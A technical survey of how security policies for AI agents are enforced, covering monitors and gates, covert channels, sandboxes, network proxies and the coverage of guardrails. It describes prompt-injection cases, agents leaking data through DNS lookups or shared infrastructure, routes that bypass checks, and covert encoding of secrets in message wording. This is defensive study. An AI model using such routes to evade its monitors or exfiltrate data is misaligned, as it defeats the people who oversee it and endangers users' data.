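In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. He showed that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A monitor can observe only the steps so far, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that later steps might correct. It also has to reject every forbidden run after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run must have a bad prefix, which is a finite opening sequence that no later steps can make acceptable.

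One of Schneider's example policies forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", so it remembers only one bit however long the program runs. If the program tries to send a message in the second state, the monitor terminates it. However, the monitor must count every way of sending a message as a "send", and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system.

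Not every safety property is enforceable. One example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. It is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix, which ends when the time runs out. But a monitor can't enforce it, because it can't stop time, and terminating the program doesn't give the user the resource. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count. A rule that the assistant must confirm each payment within 24 hours is also a safety property because of its deadline, but a gate that can only block can't produce the confirmation.

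Blocking additional actions never violates a safety policy of this kind, so an operator can run several monitors at once and enforce all their policies. But a monitor that blocks every action also satisfies all of these policies, so a useful definition of enforcement has to specify which actions the monitor must allow.

### Monitors that hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) requires a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that whatever takes effect obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that the monitor preserves the behaviour of runs that already obey the policy. Under these requirements, a monitor that can only terminate a program can still enforce only safety properties.

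An edit automaton is a more powerful monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later. Suppose a policy requires any program that takes an action to eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only terminate the program would have to stop its first action or risk the record never appearing. An edit automaton instead holds the actions back while reporting to the program that they have succeeded. When the program writes the record, the automaton releases everything at once. If the program never writes it, none of the actions take effect, which the policy permits. Databases treat transactions in a similar way, making a group of changes visible only when the group is complete.

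This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far satisfies the property. The automaton can release the held actions at those points. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

The method fails, for example, on the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. If the program can have only one file open at a time, the automaton can release the actions it is holding whenever the file closes. With several files, the program could open the second before closing the first, open the third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close every file, but after the first opening some file would always be open, so the automaton could never release anything.

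For agents, the more serious limit is that many actions need a response from outside. A monitor can't simulate sending an email and wait for the reply before approving it, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent. Tether, the gate built by Sistla and colleagues, has the same limit with network requests.

### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Ray studies which policies a gate can enforce when it must decide immediately and can't undo what it allows. The gate can base its decision on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. Ray assumes for this result that the answers are always correct. He also requires a strict form of transparency, in which the gate may not block or change any action in a run that complies with the policy.

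Under these conditions, a deterministic gate can enforce a policy (other than one that forbids every trace) if and only if two things hold:

- The policy is a safety property.
- The gate can recognise the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite beginnings that some continuation can still turn into a permitted trace.

To recognize good prefixes, Ray gives the gate a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including one for each recipient or other key. The theorem covers whatever a gate with this kind of memory can compute. For gates that can run any program, the second condition is that some program can decide whether a prefix is good.

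The two conditions are sufficient, and the proof is fairly easy. The gate tracks the run so far, checks whether each proposed action would turn a good prefix into a bad one, and blocks any that would. The actions that take effect then always form a good prefix, so the gate is sound. A compliant run never contains a bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with it.

To show that the policy must be a safety property, suppose that a gate enforces a policy that isn't one. Then there is a forbidden trace *x* with no bad prefix, so after any number of steps some permitted continuation still exists. Now let an agent propose the actions of *x* one at a time:

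1. At step *t*, choose a permitted trace *z* that has the same first *t* actions as *x*.
2. An agent following *z* would be complying with the policy, so transparency requires the gate to allow its first *t* actions.
3. Up to this point, the gate has exactly the same information about *x* as it would have about *z*. Because it is deterministic, it must make the same decision, and it allows the next action of *x*.
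4. This holds at every step, so the whole of *x* takes effect, although the policy forbids it.

The gate is therefore unsound, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the policy. Soundness here means that the complete trace belongs to *P*. Ray's formal definition requires only that no bad prefix takes effect. The two definitions agree for safety properties, but *x* has no bad prefix, so the proof needs the stronger one.

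The last step is to show that the gate's own program can recognise good prefixes. We run the gate on any finite sequence of actions and reject the sequence as soon as the gate does anything other than allow an action. Transparency ensures that the gate allows all of a good prefix, and soundness ensures that it stops a bad one.

A gate can't enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows the assistant's first payment, the assistant may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't recover the money. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interfere with a compliant run, because the assistant might have confirmed the payment afterward. Substituting a different action also changes the compliant run, while substituting an equivalent payment leaves the gate with the same decision. Making random decisions doesn't help either.

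An operator who wants payments confirmed can change either the rule or the action. The rule can become "No payment before a confirmation", a safety property that the gate can enforce by storing one bit per payment. Alternatively, if the bank offers payment orders that lapse unless someone confirms them, the assistant can place one without risking an unconfirmed payment. Either change may require the supplier or the bank to work differently.

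The theorem does not cover rules that rely on a fallible judge, which Ray analyses separately as a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Ray's reruns of an agent with a gate also showed that blocking an action can change what the agent tries next, whereas the theorem treats a blocked action as having no effect.

### A cap enforced exactly as written

The transfer cap meets both conditions because the gate only has to store the running totals. Suppose the cap is 500 and the assistant proposes four transfers to the same supplier in one day.

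| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | Allow |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | Allow |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | Block |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | Allow |

The blocked transfer adds nothing to the total, so the last one fits within the limit. The gate has stopped only the one transfer that would have broken the rule.

Now suppose the assistant proposes sending 500 to each of three recipients on the same day. The gate allows all three transfers because each recipient has a separate total and none exceeds 500. The user has lost 1,500 in a day. If the rule was meant to limit how much a hijacked assistant could spend, it doesn't do that, even though the gate enforced it perfectly.

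A second cap on the total across all recipients would fix this, and the same kind of gate can enforce it. Other gaps are easy to overlook. Because the totals reset each day, the assistant could send 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after. If the gate identifies recipients by account number, a supplier with two accounts can receive twice the cap.

### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

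A program that checks rules before use could catch some of the mistakes in them. For example, a rule that blocks transfers when the day's total is both above 500 and below 400 will never block anything, although an operator might think it works. Ray proves that no checker can find every such rule if the policy language is sufficiently rich.

Two counters that rules can raise, lower, and test for zero are enough to make it undecidable whether a policy ever blocks anything. A machine with a finite list of instructions and two such counters can, with suitable encoding, carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will halt. Ray shows how to turn any of these machines into a policy. Each instruction becomes a state of the policy, and the gate carries out one instruction each time the agent takes an action called "tick". Reaching the halt instruction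 counts as a violation, so the policy can block something only if the machine halts. A checker that could always tell whether a policy ever blocks anything could therefore also solve the halting problem.

The gate can still enforce such a policy, since it only has to carry out one instruction per action. No program can, in general, predict whether the rule will ever matter.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which a checker can always answer the question. Its main restrictions are these:

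- Counters can rise but never fall.
- A rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter.
- When a rule keeps separate counters for each recipient, an action can read and change only the counters of the recipient it names.
- Different parts of the policy can't depend on one another's counters or states.

These restrictions make the number of cases finite. If the cap is 500, the checker can treat all totals above 500 as one value, because a total that passes 500 can never come back down. It therefore needs only 502 values, from 0 to 500 and "more than 500". It also needs to consider only one recipient, because all recipients start with the same total and don't affect one another. If a sequence of transfers breaks the cap for some recipient, the transfers to that recipient alone would also break it.

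The checker can then search through the remaining cases. The problem is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, though the search may take a very long time. The language can still express transfer caps, rate limits, authentication before access, and a ban on sending after revocation.

The language cannot express the rule that payments out must never exceed payments in, because the rule compares two counters. The language must ban such comparisons because the difference between two rising counters can rise and fall, and comparing them shows when that difference is zero. The difference would then act as the kind of counter that made the question undecidable. Someone who needs a rule like this may still be able to analyse it individually, but loses the guarantee that a checker will always reach an answer.

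### Information leaks and the confinement problem

In its strict form, "never reveal confidential information" is not a safety property, because it isn't a property of single traces. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else owns, and who wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to that owner.

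The program can leak data even if its messages and files are blocked. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode data in the amount. It could also vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine could read the signal from changes in speed. Lampson called paths of this last kind, which were never meant for communication, *covert channels*. Even a tiny effect on the machine's speed can carry data reliably, though perhaps very slowly, because the sender can use a code that corrects for noise.

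Lampson wrote that forbidding a program to call any other program is sufficient to confine it, but he considered this rule quite impractical. The alternative is to find and block every channel, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends the problem from programs with a known specification to agents that have learned to act strategically. An email assistant's messages are a much wider legitimate channel than a bill, since the assistant can choose every word it sends.

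Even if it could observe every channel, a monitor of single runs also couldn't check *noninterference*, the standard formal requirement that a secret have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Clarkson and Schneider explain that a single run isn't enough to judge this because noninterference depends on what would have happened had the secret been different. They call requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*.

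*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges meetings and is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user has the same free times in two possible weeks. In one, Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, Monday's appointment is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. The user is free at both times offered, so either offer looks harmless. But if the reason for Monday's appointment caused the difference, the offer reveals something about that reason.

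In symbols, let *low*(*t*) be the request and other permitted inputs in run *t*, *D*(*t*) the part of the calendar that the assistant may reveal, and *out*(*t*) what it discloses. The policy requires, for every pair of possible runs *t* and *t′*:

*low*(*t*) = *low*(*t′*) and *D*(*t*) = *D*(*t′*) ⇒ *out*(*t*) = *out*(*t′*)

A single run always satisfies this condition, because its output equals itself. Any run flagged by a monitor that examines one run at a time therefore complies when taken alone. Pandey and colleagues conclude that such a monitor can't detect any violation of the policy if it never raises a false alarm. A more intelligent judge would face the same limit, because a single run doesn't contain the information it needs. When nine language models checked the actions in a pair of runs like these one at a time, they approved nearly all of them. The same models flagged the problem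 when they saw both runs together.

A monitor can still prevent leaks if the operator accepts false alarms. For example, it could block every message to outsiders after the assistant has read the reasons for appointments. Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing information flow likewise enforce a stricter policy that also rules out some harmless runs. Tether's cautious treatment of scripts works this way. It would be simpler for the calendar tool to return only free and busy times, so that the model never receives the reasons.

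Another option is to run the assistant on two calendars that differ only in the reasons and compare the results. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed does this. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a single difference may mean nothing, and even statistical evidence requires many runs. Even a monitor that compares runs cannot check some requirements. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) considers a rule that every run must look, to outsiders, like some run that began in a public state. If no matching run has appeared yet, the monitor has no general way to determine whether one will appear later.

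Blocking more actions can't violate a safety policy, but it can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit leaves a program that always reveals it.

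Formal guarantees for agents can also exclude some channels by design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that track information flow, uses a weaker form of noninterference that doesn't fully rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. An outsider might therefore learn something when an assistant never replies. The model limits how much can leak this way, depending on how often the program fails to finish.

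Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative to closing them. *AgenticOS* (2026), an operating system design for agents, takes this approach. It sends outside requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes, and can restrict sensitive messages to templates. These measures reduce the capacity but can't bring it to zero. If a template leaves a choice among eight equally acceptable wordings, each message can carry three bits. A 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so an agent could use 18 messages to send one to someone who knew the code. With a limit of ten messages a day, sending them would take two days.

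## Sandboxes and network limits

A gate in the harness can inspect an agent's shell command before it runs, but cannot control the programs that the command launches. A sandbox limits those programs too, because everything started inside it inherits the same restrictions on files, processes and networks. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, recommends operating-system limits for this reason in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Attackers often get around a list of approved commands by having an approved program start a forbidden one, but the operating system restricts the forbidden program however it starts.

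A sandbox contains a command without interpreting it, so it can't distinguish a payment to a plumber from a payment to a thief if both go through the same payment service.

### What each layer separates from the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, the agent's programs can reach through system calls.

In the lightest kind of sandbox, the agent's programs run as ordinary processes, and the host's kernel blocks some of their requests. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework restricts a command and everything it starts to the files and connections that a profile permits. On Linux, the bubblewrap tool gives a command its own restricted view of the files and the network. Containers, which package a program with its own set of files, offer similar separation. But as Anthropic points out, programs in containers still make system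 calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let an agent's program escape.

A system-call filter reduces this exposure by blocking calls that the program doesn't need. The Linux filter, seccomp, is poorly suited to protecting particular files because it has no easy access to a file's path. The coding tool Cursor therefore uses seccomp to block unsafe calls and another kernel feature, Landlock, to restrict access to files, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026).

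gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and handles the system calls itself. According to gVisor's introduction to its security, the Sentry makes only limited calls to the host's kernel, and its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. An attacker who took over the Sentry would still have to get past the host's kernel, with fewer calls available for the attempt.

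A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own complete kernel. The processor keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's, and a program called the virtual machine monitor provides a few simulated devices. Prasakis (2026) explains in *SideKernel* that a hostile agent would have to escape the monitor to reach the host. An agent that took complete control of the microVM's kernel would still be confined.

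Running an agent on a separate physical machine removes the shared kernel and monitor, but the agent still needs a way to receive tasks and deliver results. The two machines may also share storage, a login system or a software repository. The agents at OpenAI that compromised two companies' systems got past their isolation through shared infrastructure of this kind.

| Layer | What it separates | What it still shares with the host | What must be free of flaws |
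|---|---|---|---|
| Process and file isolation | A program from files, processes and networks outside its limits | The whole kernel | The host's kernel and the list of restrictions |
| System-call filter | A program from kernel functions it doesn't need | The kernel functions that the filter permits | The filter and the kernel code behind permitted calls |
| gVisor | A program from most of the host's kernel | The few calls that the Sentry makes | The Sentry, and then the kernel code behind its calls |
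| MicroVM | A whole operating system from the host's | The processor, memory and simulated devices | The virtual machine monitor and the processor's separation of memory |
| Separate machine | All hardware and software | The network and any common accounts or services | The network controls and the common services |

Isolation at any of these levels doesn't protect what the operator deliberately shares. If a virtual machine has write access to a project folder on the host, the agent can destroy everything in that folder. The program that provides the folder also has to work correctly. Anthropic warns that the program must follow links before it checks whether a path is permitted, because a link inside the folder may point to a file outside it.

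Running an agent on a different machine can also change who is at risk. Anthropic's chat service runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this removes the danger to the user's computer, so the company has to protect its own infrastructure and isolate customers from one another.

### Denying traffic by default

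A sandbox that limits only file access protects the host but not the data inside the sandbox, since a program can send out anything it can read. The usual remedy is to block all outgoing traffic except through a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and keeps a list of approved destinations. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux gives commands no other connection to the network, so a program that ignores the proxy fails to connect.

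Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a microVM for agents that has no network card at all. Its only channels to the outside are a few connections to a trusted program on the host. When a program in the microVM asks to reach an approved site, that program acts as a proxy and proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the site's numerical address and refuses if the address belongs to the host, a private network or a cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials.
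2. It asks a separate signing program, which the agent can't reach, to decide on the connection and record the decision.
3. It connects to the address it has already checked. A second lookup could return a different address.
4. If the connection is encrypted, it checks that the server name the program announces is the one it asked for, and only then forwards any data.

If the site isn't on the list, a person on the host has up to two minutes to approve it. The proxy doesn't look up the site's address before it is approved, because the lookup could carry data to whoever runs the site's name servers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter didn't cover.

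Some proxies are less strict. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes Codex's address check as best-effort and advises operators who expect hostile name servers to add controls at a lower level. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the site name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program might reach an unapproved site by disguising the connection as one to an approved site.

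### Credentials that the agent never holds

The payments assistant needs a token, a secret string that proves its authority to the payment service. If the token is in the sandbox, the agent can read it and may be able to leak it. Ghosh's system avoids this by keeping the token on the host:

1. The operator gives the token to the proxy and specifies which sites may receive it and in which field of a request.
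2. A program in the microVM gets a random placeholder in its place.
3. The program sends a payment request containing the placeholder.
4. If the site and the field match, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The proxy removes the token from the response, in case the payment service repeats it.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. It uses a certificate that the microVM trusts, valid only for the sites that receive credentials. The proxy is therefore part of the trusted computing base and can read everything the agent sends to those sites. It can't check other encrypted connections for leaks, but the agent holds only a placeholder instead of the real credential.

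Storing a token in a secure vault doesn't protect it if a program then copies it into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the agent's code can read a secret placed in its environment, wherever the secret came from. Claude Code can also use placeholders, but only for credentials the user lists, and only if the user turns on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

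Injecting credentials at a proxy prevents theft but not misuse. If the assistant follows a hidden instruction to pay an attacker, the proxy will add the real token to that request as it would to any other. But the attacker can't take the token and use it elsewhere, and the operator can cut off its use at the proxy.

### Approved services as part of the boundary

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose network limits allow connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Anthropic had assumed that approving the address meant approving the product's normal use of it. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on the same service, even though the virtual machine and the address check both worked as designed.

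Anthropic now has a proxy that allows a request to this service only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives an agent access to everything the service at that address offers. An operator who approves a code-hosting site so that an agent can download software may also have approved uploads to any account there. Some approved services also relay data to other sites. Ghosh points out that the Go programming language's standard download service fetches material from other sites on request, so an agent could use it to send data to a site the operator never approved. Each approved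 service becomes part of the boundary, and whoever runs it can change what it offers without telling the people who approved it.

Even a service with a single function can receive any message. As Ghosh puts it, the system "decides who the agent may talk to, not what it says". Enforcing a narrower rule requires inspecting the request's contents, as Anthropic's new proxy does for one field.

Anthropic also found that its well-tested components, including gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine monitors, were dependable, but the address-checking proxy it wrote itself failed. An operator who replaces a container with a virtual machine but writes a new proxy may therefore be strengthening the part that was already less likely to fail.

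### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory, based on the most serious attacks that it found prompt injection could achieve.

*A sandbox should allow outgoing connections only to known destinations.* Otherwise an attacker can extract data or take remote control of the machine. The model itself may do little to prevent this. Anthropic found this when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Limits on file access or outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer.

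A sandbox should block writes outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working on. The rest of the machine contains files that run automatically when the user opens a terminal, and programs that the user runs daily. If an agent changes one of these, its code can run later outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from writing to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace, with no option for the user to approve a change. Only the user should be able to edit these files, by hand, because they can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. Zed, another code editor, likewise doesn't let its agent even request permission to write to the folder that holds a project's version history, because hooks there would run outside the sandbox.

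The red team also recommends six further controls:

- Prevent reads outside the workspace, which makes it harder to explore the machine and find secrets.
- Put the whole editor in the sandbox, including hooks and the programs that supply tools, since these otherwise run without its limits.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization, so that a kernel flaw doesn't expose the host.
- Ask the user each time an action would cross the boundary. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to ask once and then permit repeats.
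- Inject secrets from outside, so that the agent doesn't share in them.
- Limit how long a sandbox lasts, so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it.

NVIDIA combines these controls in tiers. The first is a company-wide list of forbidden files that no user can override. The agent may then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and perform specific operations that the operator has listed. Everything else requires the user's approval. The guidance doesn't cover mistakes in the agent's output, such as a wrong payment through an approved service.

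### How Claude Code and Codex are confined

Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code has one too, but the user or an administrator has to turn it on. The table shows what each sandbox does with its standard settings.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
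| Network | Approved sites only, with an empty list at first | Off |
| Protected files in the workspace | Claude Code's settings, hooks, and some version-control and editor files | Codex's settings, agent files and the version history |
| When a command needs more access | May ask to run the command outside the sandbox | Asks for approval |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Hooks and local tool servers (separate programs that give the agent more tools) run with the user's full access. To confine all of these, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or a similar sandbox. Sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user forbids it.

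A user may lose the sandbox's protection without noticing. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting prevents it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and if the user has already written a rule allowing that command without a prompt, the retry is approved automatically. Administrators can turn off retries outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, approving a site once also allows it for the rest of the session, which goes against NVIDIA's advice on repeated approval.

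Codex leaves fewer of these choices to the user at first, but turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the proxy that applies the list of sites. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a newer system for defining these limits, a custom profile can also make Codex's own settings folder writable. Claude Code protects its settings from sandboxed commands unless the user turns off file isolation altogether.

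The cloud version of Codex separates setup from the agent's work. Setup can use the network and any secrets the user has provided, for example to install software. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows network access. For tools that act on outside services, Codex always requires approval if the tool's own description labels it destructive. This protection depends on the description being accurate.

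### Speed, failures and prompts

The slowdown depends on what the agent's programs do. gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for an ordinary Linux call, so a million calls would take about 0.7 seconds longer. gVisor's *Production guide* accordingly predicts that databases and other programs that use files or the network heavily will slow down, while programs that mostly calculate will run at nearly full speed.

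For many agents, the model's response time is much longer than the delay a sandbox adds. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a healthcare system, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the delay per connection was at most 1% of the response time. The slower file access would affect an agent that compiles a large program more.

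Virtual machines also take time to start and use more memory, so Cursor's developers chose Seatbelt instead on macOS. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks for Cowork because users without technical training can't be expected to judge shell commands. It first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at startup then made the product unusable. Now the part that communicates with the model runs outside, and only the code it executes runs inside. Some companies also objected that their security software couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

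Sandboxes also cause ordinary work to fail. In Claude Code's sandbox, the container tool Docker doesn't work, and most database programs can't connect even to an approved site because they ignore the proxy. When Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, agents kept retrying it until the developers changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that performance on Cursor's internal benchmark then improved significantly, but they don't say by how much or how many tasks still failed.

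The clearest measured benefit of sandboxing is fewer interruptions. Anthropic's sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, and Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its other agents. These figures don't measure how much harm was avoided. Users had approved about 93% of Claude Code's prompts, so they would probably have approved most of the ones the sandbox removed. The sandbox limits the damage in cases where approval would have been a mistake.

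In Prasakis's informal survey, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38%) currently used a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were about networking and having to set up their tools again (8 mentions each), followed by sharing files (7). Prasakis recruited people through professional and university contacts, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

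### The payments assistant inside a sandbox

Suppose the operator runs the email and payments assistant in a microVM with no network card. A proxy on the host allows connections only to the mail service, the payment service and the model's provider, and adds the credentials for each. If the assistant follows a hidden instruction to upload the customer file to an unknown site, the proxy blocks the connection. The assistant's three rules are harder to enforce.

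The sandbox can enforce most of the rule on revocation. When the user revokes access, the proxy closes its connections to the mail service and stops supplying the mail credential, which it can do without reading any emails. However, if the mail service offers delayed sending, an email that the assistant scheduled at eleven for one o'clock will still go out after a revocation at noon, so the operator also has to cancel scheduled messages at the mail service.

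The sandbox can't enforce the transfer cap by checking destinations, because transfers of 50 and 5,000 use the same approved connection, and the list of sites contains no amounts or daily totals. On its own, the sandbox could only prevent transfers over the cap by blocking the payment service, which would stop all transfers.

It also can't enforce the rule on personal data. Every email goes to the mail service first, so approving that service permits emails to people who aren't on the user's list. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping files with personal data out of the microVM, but the assistant may need some of them.

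The proxy already decrypts payment requests to add the token, so the operator could also program it to apply the cap to each transfer. It would then be a gate like those in the earlier sections. The sandbox makes this gate more dependable, since the agent can't reach the stored totals and its programs have no other route to the payment service. The rule on personal data would still need a judge to read the emails.

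The arrangement also depends on where the tools run. According to OpenAI's guidance, connections to remote tool servers come from OpenAI's own service, not from the customer's sandbox. If the assistant made payments through a remote tool, its transfers would bypass the operator's proxy, and neither the list of sites nor the cap would apply to them.

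## Which of an agent's actions reach a check

A payment made through a remote tool would bypass the operator's proxy even if nobody could alter the proxy and it never made a mistake. Whether a guardrail works therefore also depends on its coverage, the share of the ways an agent can cause an effect that pass through a check. Saltzer and Schroeder called for full coverage, which they termed "complete mediation", but products can fall well short of it. GitHub acknowledges that the firewall for its Copilot coding agent applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool. Tool servers and the programs that set up the agent's environment can connect to the internet without passing through the firewall.

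### Gateways, harnesses and kernels

Suppose the payments assistant sends 450 to a plumber by calling a payment tool on another machine. The operator could check this action at several points.

A *gateway* is a program on the network between the harness and its tool servers. It receives the whole request, including the tool's name, the recipient and the amount. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controls of this kind, points out that the gateway doesn't receive the user's original instructions unless the harness passes them on. The gateway also receives nothing when the agent acts without a tool server, for example by deleting a local file.

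A *check inside the harness* runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. It can read the conversation as well as the call, so it has the most information for deciding whether the user wanted a particular payment. But it covers only the calls that the harness's developers have routed through it. If they later add a tool and forget to connect it to the check, that tool's calls go unchecked.

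A *check in the kernel* runs when a program asks the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. The operator attaches the check to hooks, which are fixed points in the kernel's code. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), the hook determines when the check runs and what it can observe. For the plumber's payment, the check might detect that a particular process connected to an address and sent 900 bytes. The bytes are normally encrypted, so the check can't read the amount or the recipient.

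Thousands of different actions turn into the same few kinds of system call, so a check on those calls can catch actions that nobody anticipated but can barely distinguish an email from a payment. Errico concludes that kernel checks suit absolute bans, such as a ban on connecting to a known malicious address, but can't by themselves determine whether an action fits what the user asked for.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel-level control that uses labels that spread, as Tether's do, to block network connections from any process that may hold data from a protected file. It can therefore stop an agent from reading a sensitive file and then sending data out, a sequence that Errico considers the kernel a poor place to detect. A kernel check can use a good deal of information about earlier events, but it still lacks the contents of files and the purpose of the work.

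Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules that 64 popular software projects had written for their coding agents. About 45% concerned events that a kernel hook could check, such as running a command or deleting a file. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style. Most rules in the first two groups also left out a detail the check would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. ActPlane has a model look up these details and write the precise rule.

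### Fifteen routes to an effect

In *guardscope*, a framework for measuring coverage, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which a model's decision can turn into an effect. They compare eight designs, from no control to a check in the kernel. A route is *checked* if it crosses a point where the control applies its policy, *prevented* if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a ban on direct network connections, and *bypassed* if neither happens.

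The table groups the routes by family and shows how many each of three designs checks, according to the researchers' analysis. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the operator connected the parts.

| Family | Routes | Simple gateway | Harness's own permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside the harness's own process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other programs that the harness starts | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
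| Network connections outside the tool system | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Calls to remote tool servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to tool servers on the same machine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tools that call other tools | 1 | Depends | 0 | 1 |
| Delegation to another agent | 1 | Depends | Depends | 1 |
| Work handed to a scheduler or similar service | 1 | 0 | 0 | Depends |
| Effects and messages that involve no tool call | 3 | 0, and 1 depends | 0 | 3 |
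| **Total certain to be checked** | **15** | **1** | **5** | **13** |

The intermediate designs add little coverage. A gateway that also carries the traffic to local tool servers checks three routes, and a network block can prevent the use of one more. A separate policy engine inside the harness checks the same five routes as the harness's permissions.

Five routes bypass every design below the kernel:

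- operations that the harness's own process performs directly
- messages to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on
- background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them has finished
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

An operator who uses a gateway as well as the harness's permissions gets more information about some tool calls, but still has no check on any of these five routes.

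The first of the five is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example of direct operations, but Anthropic says permission rules govern those tools. Claude Code therefore checks the tool call, though not the file operation that follows.

The totals also give every route equal weight. If the payments assistant has no shell and all its tools are on remote servers, nearly all its actions may take one route, which a simple gateway could cover. A coding agent is likely to use many more routes. The list of routes was compiled from real harnesses and refined in discussion with AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete.

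### Measuring what a control misses

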